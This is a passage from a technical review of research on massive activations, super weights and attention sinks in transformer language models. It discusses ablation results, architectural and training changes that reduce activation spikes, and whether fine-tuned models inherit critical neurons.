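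| Angle to the original vector | 0° | 10.7° | 86.3° |

Cutting the spike by three quarters lowers its normalised value by only 3 percent. The other coordinates grow almost fourfold but remain small, and the vector turns by about 11 degrees. Removing the spike entirely turns the vector almost perpendicular to the original and makes the other coordinates about 16 times their original size.

Yu and colleagues found that zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B shrinks the massive activation by 75 percent. A reduction like this looks harmless in the table, yet the model collapses, which is a problem for the explanation. The collapse that Qin and colleagues saw after shrinking their critical neurons to 30 percent may pose the same problem.

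The toy example may make the spike too dominant. If the other coordinates were 10 instead of 1, the same 75 percent cut would turn the vector by 36 degrees. Real models also tend to have more than one spiking coordinate. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507. If one of them disappeared, the other would still keep the remaining coordinates small, but the vector would turn by about 31 degrees if the smaller spike were lost and about 59 degrees if the larger were lost. Later blocks that rely on the vector's exact direction could then fail.

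### From a constant vector to an attention sink

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each available token. Each available token's score is the dot product of the query and that token's key. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives the attention weights that determine how much the head draws from each token.

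A key is a linear function of the token's normalised vector. For a token with a massive activation, such as the first token, only the few spiking coordinates contribute much, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that many heads have queries closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. These heads give the first token a high score by default.

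A moderately higher score is enough to create a sink. Suppose a head gives 100 ordinary tokens a score of −5 each and the first token a score of 1. The first token then receives 80 percent of the attention. If its score also drops to −5, it receives 1 percent, and the other 99 percent is spread over tokens that normally receive very little. Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B from the third layer onwards, where many of the scores between ordinary tokens were negative and those for the spiking tokens were slightly positive.

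Softmax requires a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful, and a sink token is a harmless default place for that attention. What a sink token contributes is nearly identical for every token in the text, so it acts like a constant added to the head's output. In many heads this contribution is close to zero, so attending to the sink effectively switches the head off.

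If the spike disappears, these heads may mix information from many irrelevant tokens into the residual stream, in layer after layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the first part of this in Llama 3 8B in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They discarded only what the first layer's feed-forward block writes for the special token that marks the start of the text. Between 85 and 100 percent of the heads in the affected layers normally give this token at least 30 percent of their attention on average, but none did after the change.

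That experiment removes everything the block writes for the token, including any useful information. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped only three coordinates with massive activations in the same model, and the sink still disappeared. Li also calculated how much repeated attention could temporarily amplify differences between tokens. This measure rose from 1.4 to 7.4 without the sink. The sinks therefore seem to stabilise the flow of information between tokens, although the measure describes only the attention weights and does not show the effect on the text.

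### How late blocks cancel the spike

Only one or a few late blocks cancel the spike by adding opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 of 64 does this. In Llama 2 13B, a feed-forward block and the attention block after it do this (blocks 78 and 79 of 80).

Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by approximating each layer with a single matrix. If x is a spiking vector and R is the matrix for everything the layer adds, cancellation requires Rx ≈ −x, so the spike must lie along an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue. In Llama 2 7B, they found such an eigenvector in the 31st of the 32 layers, the layer that contains block 62. The direction that the approximation stretches most, which they call the singular defect direction, also predicts the spike's direction to within about 6 degrees in the second layer and within 3 degrees in the 31st.

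Their approximation leaves out the division by the vector's length, which could matter in a damaged model. A late block receives the normalised vector, which barely changes when a spike shrinks. In the toy example, a feed-forward block tuned to cancel a spike of 1,000 would receive 62.0 instead of 63.9 after the 75 percent cut. Since its output grows with the square of this input, it would still subtract about 942, turning a spike of 250 into one of −692. Tracking coordinate 3968 through the last layers of Llama-7B after zeroing the super weight would show whether this overcorrection occurs. The overcorrection would directly affect only the spiking tokens, and only in the last layers, so it could hardly explain the whole collapse.

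### The model depends on a constant

Setting the massive activations to zero affects the model differently from setting them to their mean, which supports the idea that they work as a fixed part of the model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed these activations only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. In Llama 2 13B, setting two of them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered the average score on five multiple-choice tests from 71.9 to 37.5 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

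Setting the two values to their average over 100 passages left perplexity at 4.88 and the average score at 71.9 percent. The spikes normally vary little. In the 13B model, the largest has a mean of about −1,278 and a standard deviation of 15, or about 1 percent of the mean. In the 7B model, the standard deviation is about 6 percent of the mean, and fixing the values at their means was just as harmless.

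These models therefore depend on the constant part of the spike, not on the small differences between one text's spike and another's. The constant matters even though it carries no information about the prompt, because the later weights developed alongside it in training and compute the wrong thing when it is missing.

Wang and colleagues intervened one step earlier in the same mechanism, by removing the component along the trigger direction just before the step-up block of Llama 2 7B. The spikes disappeared, and the model produced random text. Interventions on the weight, the trigger and the activation thus all cause a collapse in Llama-family models.

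### What restoring the spike fails to repair

If the super weight mattered only because of the massive activation, restoring the activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues tested this in Llama-7B by zeroing the weight and restoring the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy (%) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
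| Intact | 70.1 | 73.5 | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1 | 0.5 | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored | 50.1 | 12.8 | 721 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the activation recovers about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, but this may be an overestimate. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the scores reported for the repaired model match those of the intact model to two decimal places, while its other five scores are far below the intact model's. The matching scores look like a copying error. Without these two tests, the recovery is about 31 percent.

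Restoring the activation helps less when judged by perplexity. It lowers the log-loss from 7.10 to 6.58, while the intact model's is 1.74, so it undoes only about a tenth of the damage. The restored model still has a perplexity of 721 and can't write coherent text.

The massive activation is therefore necessary in Llama 2, where zeroing it ruins the model, but restoring it is not enough to repair Llama-7B. Removing the super weight must also do other damage, possibly through its effect on ordinary tokens. The down-projection applies the same weights to every token, so the super weight also contributes to coordinate 3968 of tokens that have no spike. Each contribution is small next to the spike but may be large compared with the token's other values.

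Another possibility is that the repair was incomplete. If it restored the activation only on the first token, any spikes on full stops or newlines would have stayed damaged. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by zeroing the weight only for the first token, then only for the delimiters that spike, and then only for the remaining tokens.

### The single-layer account

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations originate in a single layer of each model, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They add that the normalisation step before the feed-forward block contributes to these activations. This step rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and in this layer the large weights coincide with the first token's large coordinates. When they removed the normalisation step, the massive activations still formed but were much smaller. When they removed the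 feed-forward block, large values still appeared on the first token for some layers but then faded.

The second result suggests that other layers can partly produce a spike. Other measurements also suggest that spikes in some models have more than one origin. Shangwen Sun and colleagues list two step-up blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that spikes in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B grow in more than one stage.

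The layer where the spikes originate is also uncertain for Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned one, whereas Mao and colleagues found the step-up block in one of the first three layers of a DeepSeek model built on the same base. Spikes in Llama 3.1 keep growing after they first appear, so the answer may depend on whether researchers look for the first large value or the steepest rise.

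Shi and colleagues think the spike makes attention too rigid, because the first token's key hardly changes with the prompt. To fix this, they set some of the first token's coordinates to zero before the attention blocks, starting where the spike appears. They choose those with the largest normalisation weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they compared this with other ways of choosing coordinates.

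| Coordinates set to zero | PIQA (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | StrategyQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 86.7 | 65.2 |
| Largest normalisation weights | 81.0 | 87.5 | 64.6 |
| Random choice | 56.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Largest activations | 49.2 | 29.1 | 51.1 |

Removing the largest activations reduces all three scores to about the level of guessing, which fits the earlier experiments. The paper's own method improves scores on the first two tests by less than one point. On StrategyQA, the paper gives the unmodified model's score as 65.2 percent in this comparison but 64.2 percent in its main results, so it is unclear whether the method helps or hurts.

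The method can zero 70 percent of the coordinates without lowering the average score on five tests, but zeroing every coordinate lowers it from 64.4 to 37.9 percent. The coordinates the model needs must therefore be mostly among the 30 percent with the smallest normalisation weights. The spiking coordinates are probably in that group.

The number of affected layers also seems to matter. In their mathematics tests, Shi and colleagues applied the method in only one layer. Zeroing the first token's entire input to attention there lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.0 to 38.3 percent and left GSM8K almost unchanged. The comparison is rough because the tests and fine-tuning data were different, but it suggests that a model can still function without the spike in one attention block and fails when every later block loses it, as happens after an early fault in the residual stream.

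### Whether spikes cause sinks

Shi and colleagues, Mingjie Sun and colleagues, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues all hold that massive activations (spikes) cause attention sinks. The strongest evidence comes from the two interventions on Llama 3 8B, in which removing the spikes from the trained model also removed its sinks.

A sink can appear before the spike. Shi and colleagues observe one in the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike first appears, although that layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the spike. They suggest that the first token's vector already points in a fixed direction by then. If so, a stable direction can be enough to produce a sink, and the spike only strengthens it. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.58 between changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in the share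 of heads with a sink.

Li adds that what maintains the sink depends on the architecture. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean, other parts of the network maintain it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues go further and call the link between spikes and sinks incidental, because models they trained with different normalisation kept their sinks without developing large spikes.

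During training, attention sinks may cause the spikes, rather than the other way around. A token that many later tokens attend to also collects training signals from all of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a "gradient sink" account in which the pressure from those signals produces the spike. In support, it cites an experiment in which weakening the signals suppressed the spikes while the sinks remained.

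These findings are compatible if they concern separate questions. A trained Llama model relies on its spikes to maintain its sinks, so removing the spikes also destroys the sinks, but a model trained without spikes can learn to form sinks in another way. Only the trained model's reliance on spikes is relevant to what happens when a finished model loses a weight.

It is less certain that losing the sinks ruins the text. Reversing the sign of every spiking coordinate would roughly reverse the first token's key, which would turn a high attention score into a low one and should weaken or remove the sink. Yet when Qin and colleagues reversed the signs of the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it did far less damage than deleting them. If these neurons produce the model's massive activations, which is plausible but unproven, the model can work despite most of the disruption to its sinks,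 and the worst damage comes from some other effect of losing the spike.

Alternatively, large spikes may keep the network from overreacting to small changes. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that spikes push a vector away from the points where neurons switch on or off, so that a small disturbance flips fewer neurons. When they zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, its accuracy fell from 63 to 26 percent. The share of predictions that stayed the same under a small, deliberately chosen disturbance fell from 59 to 2 percent. Zeroing four random activations changed little.

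In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41 to 21 percent, a severe loss but well short of a total collapse. Fahradyan and colleagues studied much smaller models than Llama-7B, and a network that has lost an essential constant might become unstable for many reasons. Researchers could test whether the text fails at the same point as the sinks by gradually shrinking the spike and then reversing it, while measuring both perplexity and sink strength.

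## Training runs that test whether the dependence is built into the architecture

Ablating components of a trained Llama model shows which ones it depends on, but not why it came to depend on them. Changing the design of a finished model does not explain this either. Without its normalisation steps, for example, Llama-7B would fail simply because its weights were trained with those steps in place.

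Researchers train several models from scratch, changing one choice at a time. If a new design prevents massive activations under the same training recipe, the old design was necessary for them under that recipe. If changing only a training setting alters the activations, the design alone does not determine them.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues made many such comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens of web text, although the settings in their appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion. For each model they report the perplexity, the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink. They count a head as having a sink if it gives, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

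### Changing the normalisation and the feed-forward block

| Change to the design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0 |
| *Normalisation* | | | |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0 |
| *Feed-forward block* | | | |
| GeLU | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3 |
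| Linear | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9 |

Sandwich normalisation rescales each block's output as well as its input. Leaving aside a learned rescaling, normalising the output in a model with 4,096 coordinates limits each value to 64, so at least nine blocks would have to add to the same coordinate to reach 520. The query-key variant also normalises the outputs, but on the input side it normalises only the queries and keys of the attention heads.

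Under ordinary normalisation, a spike in one coordinate shrinks the others. DynamicTanh avoids this by replacing normalisation with an S-shaped function, γ tanh(αx) + β, which acts on each coordinate separately.

All three changes cut the largest activation by at least 86 percent, and none made perplexity worse. A transformer of this size can therefore predict ordinary text just as well without activations in the thousands. Sun and colleagues conclude that such spikes are a by-product of pre-norm. All three models still had attention sinks.

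The feed-forward results are more surprising because the spike in released Llama models comes from a block that squares its input. The GeLU block has only a smooth threshold function between two matrices, yet its spikes were almost as large, so squaring is not required to make a spike.

In the linear and attention-only models, the spikes were smaller and grew gradually over many layers. A spike built up over many layers seems less likely to depend on one weight, but Sun and colleagues did not test this by removing weights.

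### Gated attention

Gated attention gives the model a more direct way than a sink to switch a head off. It multiplies the head's output y for each token by numbers between 0 and 1:

ỹ = σ(xW) ⊙ y

Here x is the token's normalised vector, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared gates in different positions, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models with 1.7 billion. A gate directly after attention's weighted average worked best. It cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and lowered the perplexity of a mixture-of-experts model from 6.03 to 5.76. The extra parameters do not explain the improvement, because adding experts with twice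 as many parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.96.

Sun and colleagues then varied what controls the gate.

| Gate | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0 |
| *Depends on the token's current vector* | | | |
| One per coordinate | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5 |
| One per head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4 |
| One for all heads | 10.2 | 316 | 31.2 |
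| *Cannot respond to the context* | | | |
| Fixed, one per head | 10.1 | 1,884 | 41.3 |
| Depends on position | 10.1 | 1,755 | 41.1 |
| Depends on the token's identity | 10.0 | 1,966 | 31.1 |

The context-dependent gates reduced the spike by more than 90 percent, while gates that could not respond to the context roughly halved it. This supports the idea that spikes and sinks normally help the model suppress a head's output depending on the context. A single gate for all heads removed far fewer sinks, presumably because different heads must be switched off at different times.

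Other groups found weaker effects. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a gate cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention on sinks fell by 17 percent, which was within the variation between training runs. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that models with 124 million parameters still formed a sink on the first token when a gate was the only change. These models are much smaller than those of Sun and colleagues, so scale could explain the difference, as could the details of the gate.

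Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that the gate in a trained model with about a billion parameters mostly shrinks all signals, leaving less than 5 percent of their energy whether or not they are related to a sink. After correcting for differences in scale, they found that the gate weakened sink-related patterns more, leaving 74 percent of their strength compared with 94.5 percent for other patterns. They also showed that the gate weakens the training signals that reach the first token through attention. If those signals make spikes grow, as the "gradient sink" account holds, this would explain why a gate also reduces spikes.

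### Training with a limit on activations

Reducing spikes shows that they are avoidable, but it does not show what happens when a model has to learn without them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by capping every value in the residual stream throughout training. The models had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 120 billion tokens. The table shows the final log-loss.

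| Limit on activations | Without a gate | With gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | training failed | not reported |
| 10 | training failed | 1.960 |

The gated model trained successfully with activations capped at 10 and reached a lower loss than the ungated model did with no cap. This is the best evidence that a transformer does not need massive activations if its design provides another way to perform their function.

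The failures without a gate occurred in a pre-norm model at the high learning rate that Qiu and colleagues used. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. These failures do not show that every ungated transformer needs large values, because the query-key variant that Sun and colleagues trained had no gate and its largest activation was only 92.

The learning rate may also explain why the two groups disagree about DynamicTanh. Sun and colleagues found no loss of quality, but in the 2-billion-parameter runs DynamicTanh worked only at the lowest of the learning rates tested. There it raised the log-loss from 1.964 to 2.216, which makes perplexity about 29 percent higher. (The paper gives the increase as 0.259, but that is the gap to the model with gated attention. The gap to the ordinary model is 0.252.)

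Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, which is lower than any the other group tried with DynamicTanh and about a fourteenth of the rate that group used for its ordinary model. Perhaps both designs work at a low rate but only the normalised one benefits from a higher rate. Training both designs across the same range of rates would test this.

Gated attention also left much larger activations in these runs than in Sun and colleagues' runs, reducing the maximum only from 6,000 to 2,800. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of what remained to residual sinks, which are coordinates that are large on nearly every token instead of only on the first. When a token's vector is normalised, a residual sink makes the vector's other coordinates smaller.

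The model barely uses the value of the residual sink. In one of the larger models, the learned weight that follows normalisation was as low as 0.004 at the sink's coordinate, so a normalised value of 50 would reach the next matrix as only 0.2. Losing such a coordinate could still do great harm, because all the others would become larger after normalisation.

Removing a spike can also move its function into a parameter. Qiu and colleagues added a learned vector that multiplies each coordinate just before normalisation. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and in a larger model one entry of such a vector grew to 7.19. The network can then create the outlier inside the normalisation step without carrying it in the residual stream. A model with small activations could therefore still depend on one unusually large parameter.

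### Weight decay and the length of training

Even without any change to the design, the size of the spikes varies enormously. These results are also from Sun and colleagues.

| Change to the training | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 1,447 | 18.6 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 2,723 | 39.2 |
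| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 | 63.3 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0 |

The last model's training loss counted only predictions made with at least about a thousand tokens of context. The model matched the baseline's perplexity and had far fewer sinks, but its largest activation was ten times the baseline's. The size of a spike therefore doesn't reliably indicate a model's quality or how much its heads use sinks.

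Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and when Sun and colleagues turned it off, the largest activation more than tripled. Experiments by McClendon and colleagues in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* point the same way, although the paper's subtitle, which refers to "weight-decay-driven growth", seems to contradict this. They took a model with 51 million parameters near the point where its activations peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The typical activation kept growing without decay, but with decay it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent under the usual falling rate.

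They explain the peak as a balance between two forces. Let w be the weights that write to the spiking coordinate and g the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it. The weights grow as long as

G = −(w·g) / |w|² > λ

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose the size m of the spike is proportional to |w|, and the optimiser's push gets weaker in proportion to 1/m. Then G is proportional to 1/m², and growth stops when 1/m² is proportional to λ, so

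m_peak ∝ 1/√λ

Quadrupling the weight decay should therefore halve the peak. The measured exponent was −0.51, close to the −0.5 in the formula. McClendon and colleagues chose the 1/m rule to match that measurement, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Without weight decay, the formula has no peak, which fits the continued growth they observed.

The largest activation was about half as large after training on twice as many tokens, which also fits a rise followed by a fall. But the longer run probably stretched the learning-rate schedule too, so more training may not be the only cause.

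In the 51-million-parameter model, the spike shrank even though the weights behind it grew. The length of w rose from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

Longer training may also leave a model with fewer backups. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates made up 55 percent of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at step 143,000. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered the average attention on the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The coordinates therefore partly compensate for one another at that step. The paper reports this test only for step 16,000, so it doesn't show whether they still do at step 143,000.

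The optimiser matters too. According to McClendon and colleagues, another group replaced the usual Adam optimiser with one that does not favour individual coordinates, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without it developing the usual outliers. Together, these runs contradict the view that the architecture alone makes large spikes inevitable.

### Does a protected channel remove the outliers?

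The main experimental case against treating spikes as a by-product comes from Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. Vemula reasoned that outliers might arise because the residual stream has two conflicting jobs, as working memory for the blocks and as the answer that the final step reads. To test this, Vemula split it into a scratch stream D, which blocks can overwrite, and a protected stream C, from which the model makes its prediction:

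C(i) = C(i−1) + c(i) P(D(i))

Here c(i) is a learned gate and P a learned transformation that starts out as a plain copy.

In models with 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed an outlier. The stream's largest coordinate was 7.0 times its median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. The outlier was also more than three times as large on the first token as on the average token. Stronger pressure to write sparingly to the protected stream increased this concentration. Vemula concludes that the model requires the outlier and rebuilds it wherever the answer is read out.

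A simpler explanation may be that the protected stream inherits its outlier from the scratch stream. In the equation, the protected stream is a running sum of transformed copies of the scratch stream, and both have their outlier at coordinate 22. The blocks also still read mainly from the scratch stream, so the new design does not remove any need for a spike inside attention.

The standard 290-million-parameter model is also a weak baseline. Its outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it did not show the pattern that the new design supposedly rebuilds. Vemula trained each design only once and did not ablate the outliers. The results therefore show that one alternative design fails to prevent outliers, but other designs might still prevent them.

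### Spikes in networks without attention

Fahradyan and colleagues found very large activations in two kinds of image classifier that have no attention. They trained the first, a residual MLP made of feed-forward layers with residual connections, to recognise handwritten digits. In the second, an older image network called ResNet18, activations reached about 15,000. When they removed the residual connections from an MLP, large values still arose in the first layer but faded in later ones.

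Spikes therefore do not require attention sinks, and residual connections help them persist. But the spikes in these models may not be the same phenomenon as Llama's. In the digit classifier, different digits produced large values at different coordinates, so these values carry information about the input, whereas Llama's spikes are nearly the same for every text. Fahradyan and colleagues also trained most of their models without weight decay, and in Sun and colleagues' runs, training without it greatly increased the largest activation.

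These results also do not show that image classifiers have single points of failure. In the closest test, ViT Tiny, a small image transformer, lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers zeroed its four largest activations.

### Do spikes protect a model from disturbances?

The argument by Fahradyan and colleagues that spikes protect a network rests on a distance. A simple neuron switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and the distance of the vector x from that boundary is

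|w·x + b| / |w|

A very large coordinate of x usually increases this distance. For example, if w has length 1 and its entry for the spiking coordinate is 0.1, a spike of 1,000 contributes 100 to the distance, so a disturbance of length 1 would almost never flip the neuron.

The proof leaves out attention and normalisation, as the paper acknowledges. This matters for language models because normalisation shrinks the spike before it reaches the next block. Normalisation also shrinks the rest of the vector, including any disturbance, so protection is still possible, but the proof does not cover this case.

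The experiments compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing the same number of random ones. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under an attack, a small disturbance chosen to change them.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9 | 39.8 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4 | 21.9 |
| | 4 random | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.5 | 59.4 |
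| | 4 largest | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| | 4 random | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2 | 6.6 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| | 6 random | 40.6 | 6.1 |

The random controls show that the effect is specific to the large activations, but not that their function is protection, because the loss of consistency could be a symptom of the damage. A badly damaged model may give several tokens nearly equal probabilities, so that a tiny disturbance changes which one it chooses.

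Fahradyan and colleagues also found that robustness rises at about the same time as large activations during training. Unlike the ablation, this observation doesn't involve damaging the model, but many other properties change over the same period and could be responsible for the increase in robustness. The ablation shows that the finished model needs large activations to stay accurate and stable. Neither result can show that a model trained without them would be less robust.

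A better test would attack two undamaged models of equal quality, one with activation spikes and one without. Sun and colleagues' pre-norm and query-key models would be suitable. The pre-norm model has a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 3,818, while the query-key model has a perplexity of 10.0 and a largest activation of 92.

Even a positive result would be of limited use to users. The attacks on the language models changed the vectors that represent the tokens, not the text, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle misspellings or malicious prompts. The intact Pythia model also kept only 6.6 percent of its predictions under attack, so its robustness could not fall much further.

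### Whether retraining moves the critical parts

Before training, a random seed sets the initial weights. If the architecture fixed the position of a critical component, models trained from different seeds would have it in the same place. McClendon and colleagues found that the coordinates of the spikes differ between models. The largest spike was at coordinate 207 in one of their 51-million-parameter models and at 263 in another. In three versions of Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates did not overlap. The layer where the spike first appeared also varied.

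Within a single run, the spike's coordinates are set early. In one version of Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The architecture and training recipe seem to make some spike likely, but which coordinates carry it depends on chance.

Attention heads are also only partly consistent between training runs. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five of each 12-layer design, using different seeds. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth.

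Early and late heads were generally more consistent across seeds than middle ones, which suggests that retraining changes little about what early layers do. But attention patterns can look alike for trivial reasons. The first token can attend only to itself in every model, and two heads that direct most of their attention to a sink look similar whatever else they do. The consistency scores also fell as prompts got longer.

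Bali and colleagues also ablated heads and found that, in later layers, removing the less consistent ones tended to raise perplexity more, although the correlations were small and noisy. Heads that matter in one copy may therefore have no close match in another. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, made heads more consistent in the deeper models with almost no change in perplexity.

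The residual stream was more consistent than the heads, even though the spike coordinates changed. The measure of consistency ignores rotations of the vectors, and two models can organise information in nearly the same way while storing it at different coordinates. The address of a super weight in one model is therefore unlikely to identify a critical weight in a copy trained from another seed.

### Spikes are not the same as single points of failure

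None of these training runs tested whether the resulting model collapses when it loses one weight. They measured only how large activations become. Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed activations, but only several at a time and in models that have spikes. No published experiment appears to have removed single weights from a language model whose design or training prevents massive activations.

Preventing spikes would probably remove the known failure mode, in which one weight creates a value that every later layer relies on, but it could also create new critical parts. Sandwich normalisation, for example, adds learned scaling weights at the output of every block, and nobody has tested what happens when one of them fails.

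Some released models already have suitable designs. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and Qiu and colleagues report that its largest activation is 38.5, while two coordinates exceed 1,000 in the ungated Qwen3-235B-A22B. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which also have no massive activations, give each attention head a learned sink, a number in the softmax that can absorb attention without using a real token. Losing one learned sink should directly affect only one head, whereas many heads in Llama rely on the same spike. Both model families still have residual sinks, however, and zeroing those coordinates would be an obvious first test.

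The usual search for super weights looks for activation spikes, so finding nothing in such models would show only that the spikes are gone. A fairer search would remove each neuron in turn, then test the individual weights of any neuron whose removal did serious damage. The 7-billion-parameter design that Sun and colleagues used has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so this would take many short test runs but no new training. Running this search on their pre-norm and query-key models would show whether removing the spikes also removes the single points of failure.

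## What happens to the dependence under fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates in two fine-tuned models as in the original models. Fine-tuning could still make a model depend less on those weights, so testing for this requires removing the same parts before and after fine-tuning and comparing the damage.

### Removing the same neurons before and after fine-tuning

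Qin and colleagues come closest to this test. They masked the three neurons critical to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the seven critical to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in related models.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity | Rise in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 → 51,351 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 → 22,315 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 → 33,289,073 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 → 21,410,523 | 15.4 |
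| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 → 3,850,230 | 13.5 |

All five models collapse. The rise in log-loss is 11 percent smaller in the tuned Qwen model than in its base model, and 13 percent smaller in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1, but differences this small make no practical difference to a model that has stopped working. (The main results of the same paper give the intact Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a perplexity of 10.2 instead of 6.48, without explaining why.)

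The five models in the table probably come from only two pre-training runs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is the tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Qin and colleagues do not say whether Meta trained Llama 3.1 from a new random start or continued from Llama 3, but their result suggests that the two share an ancestor. McClendon and colleagues found that spikes land on different coordinates when training starts from a different seed, so two unrelated models would be very unlikely to have the same seven fatal neurons out of hundreds of thousands of down-projection outputs.

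Qin and colleagues also write that tuned models keep the same critical neuron locations, but they did not search the related models again for this test. Masking a set of neurons can show that losing it is enough to break a model, though a new search might find a smaller or different set. Their main results include separate searches of several instruction-tuned models and of models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on the output of its reasoning model R1.

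| Size | Instruction-tuned model | Critical neurons | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | Critical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 | 11 | Qwen | 23 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5 | 10 | Qwen | 3 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 4 | Qwen | 4 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 45 | Qwen | 28 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 7 | Llama | 3 |

The last row is the most direct comparison, because DeepSeek trained its distilled model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself. The number of critical neurons fell from seven to three, possibly because the tuned model lost some of its backups. Alternatively, the search may have ranked the neurons differently, since its count includes any harmless neurons that rank above one that matters. Masking the distilled model's three neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would distinguish the two explanations.

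### Why inheritance does not point to the architecture

Qin and colleagues conclude that the dependence is a "fundamental architectural" property because it persists through different kinds of training. But a fine-tuned model also inherits its starting weights, so the dependence would persist in the same way if pre-training happened to make seven neurons indispensable and fine-tuning barely changed them.

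Separating these explanations requires comparing models with the same architecture but different starting weights. The spike coordinates differ between such models, which suggests that fine-tuned models inherit at least the position of their critical parts from pre-training.

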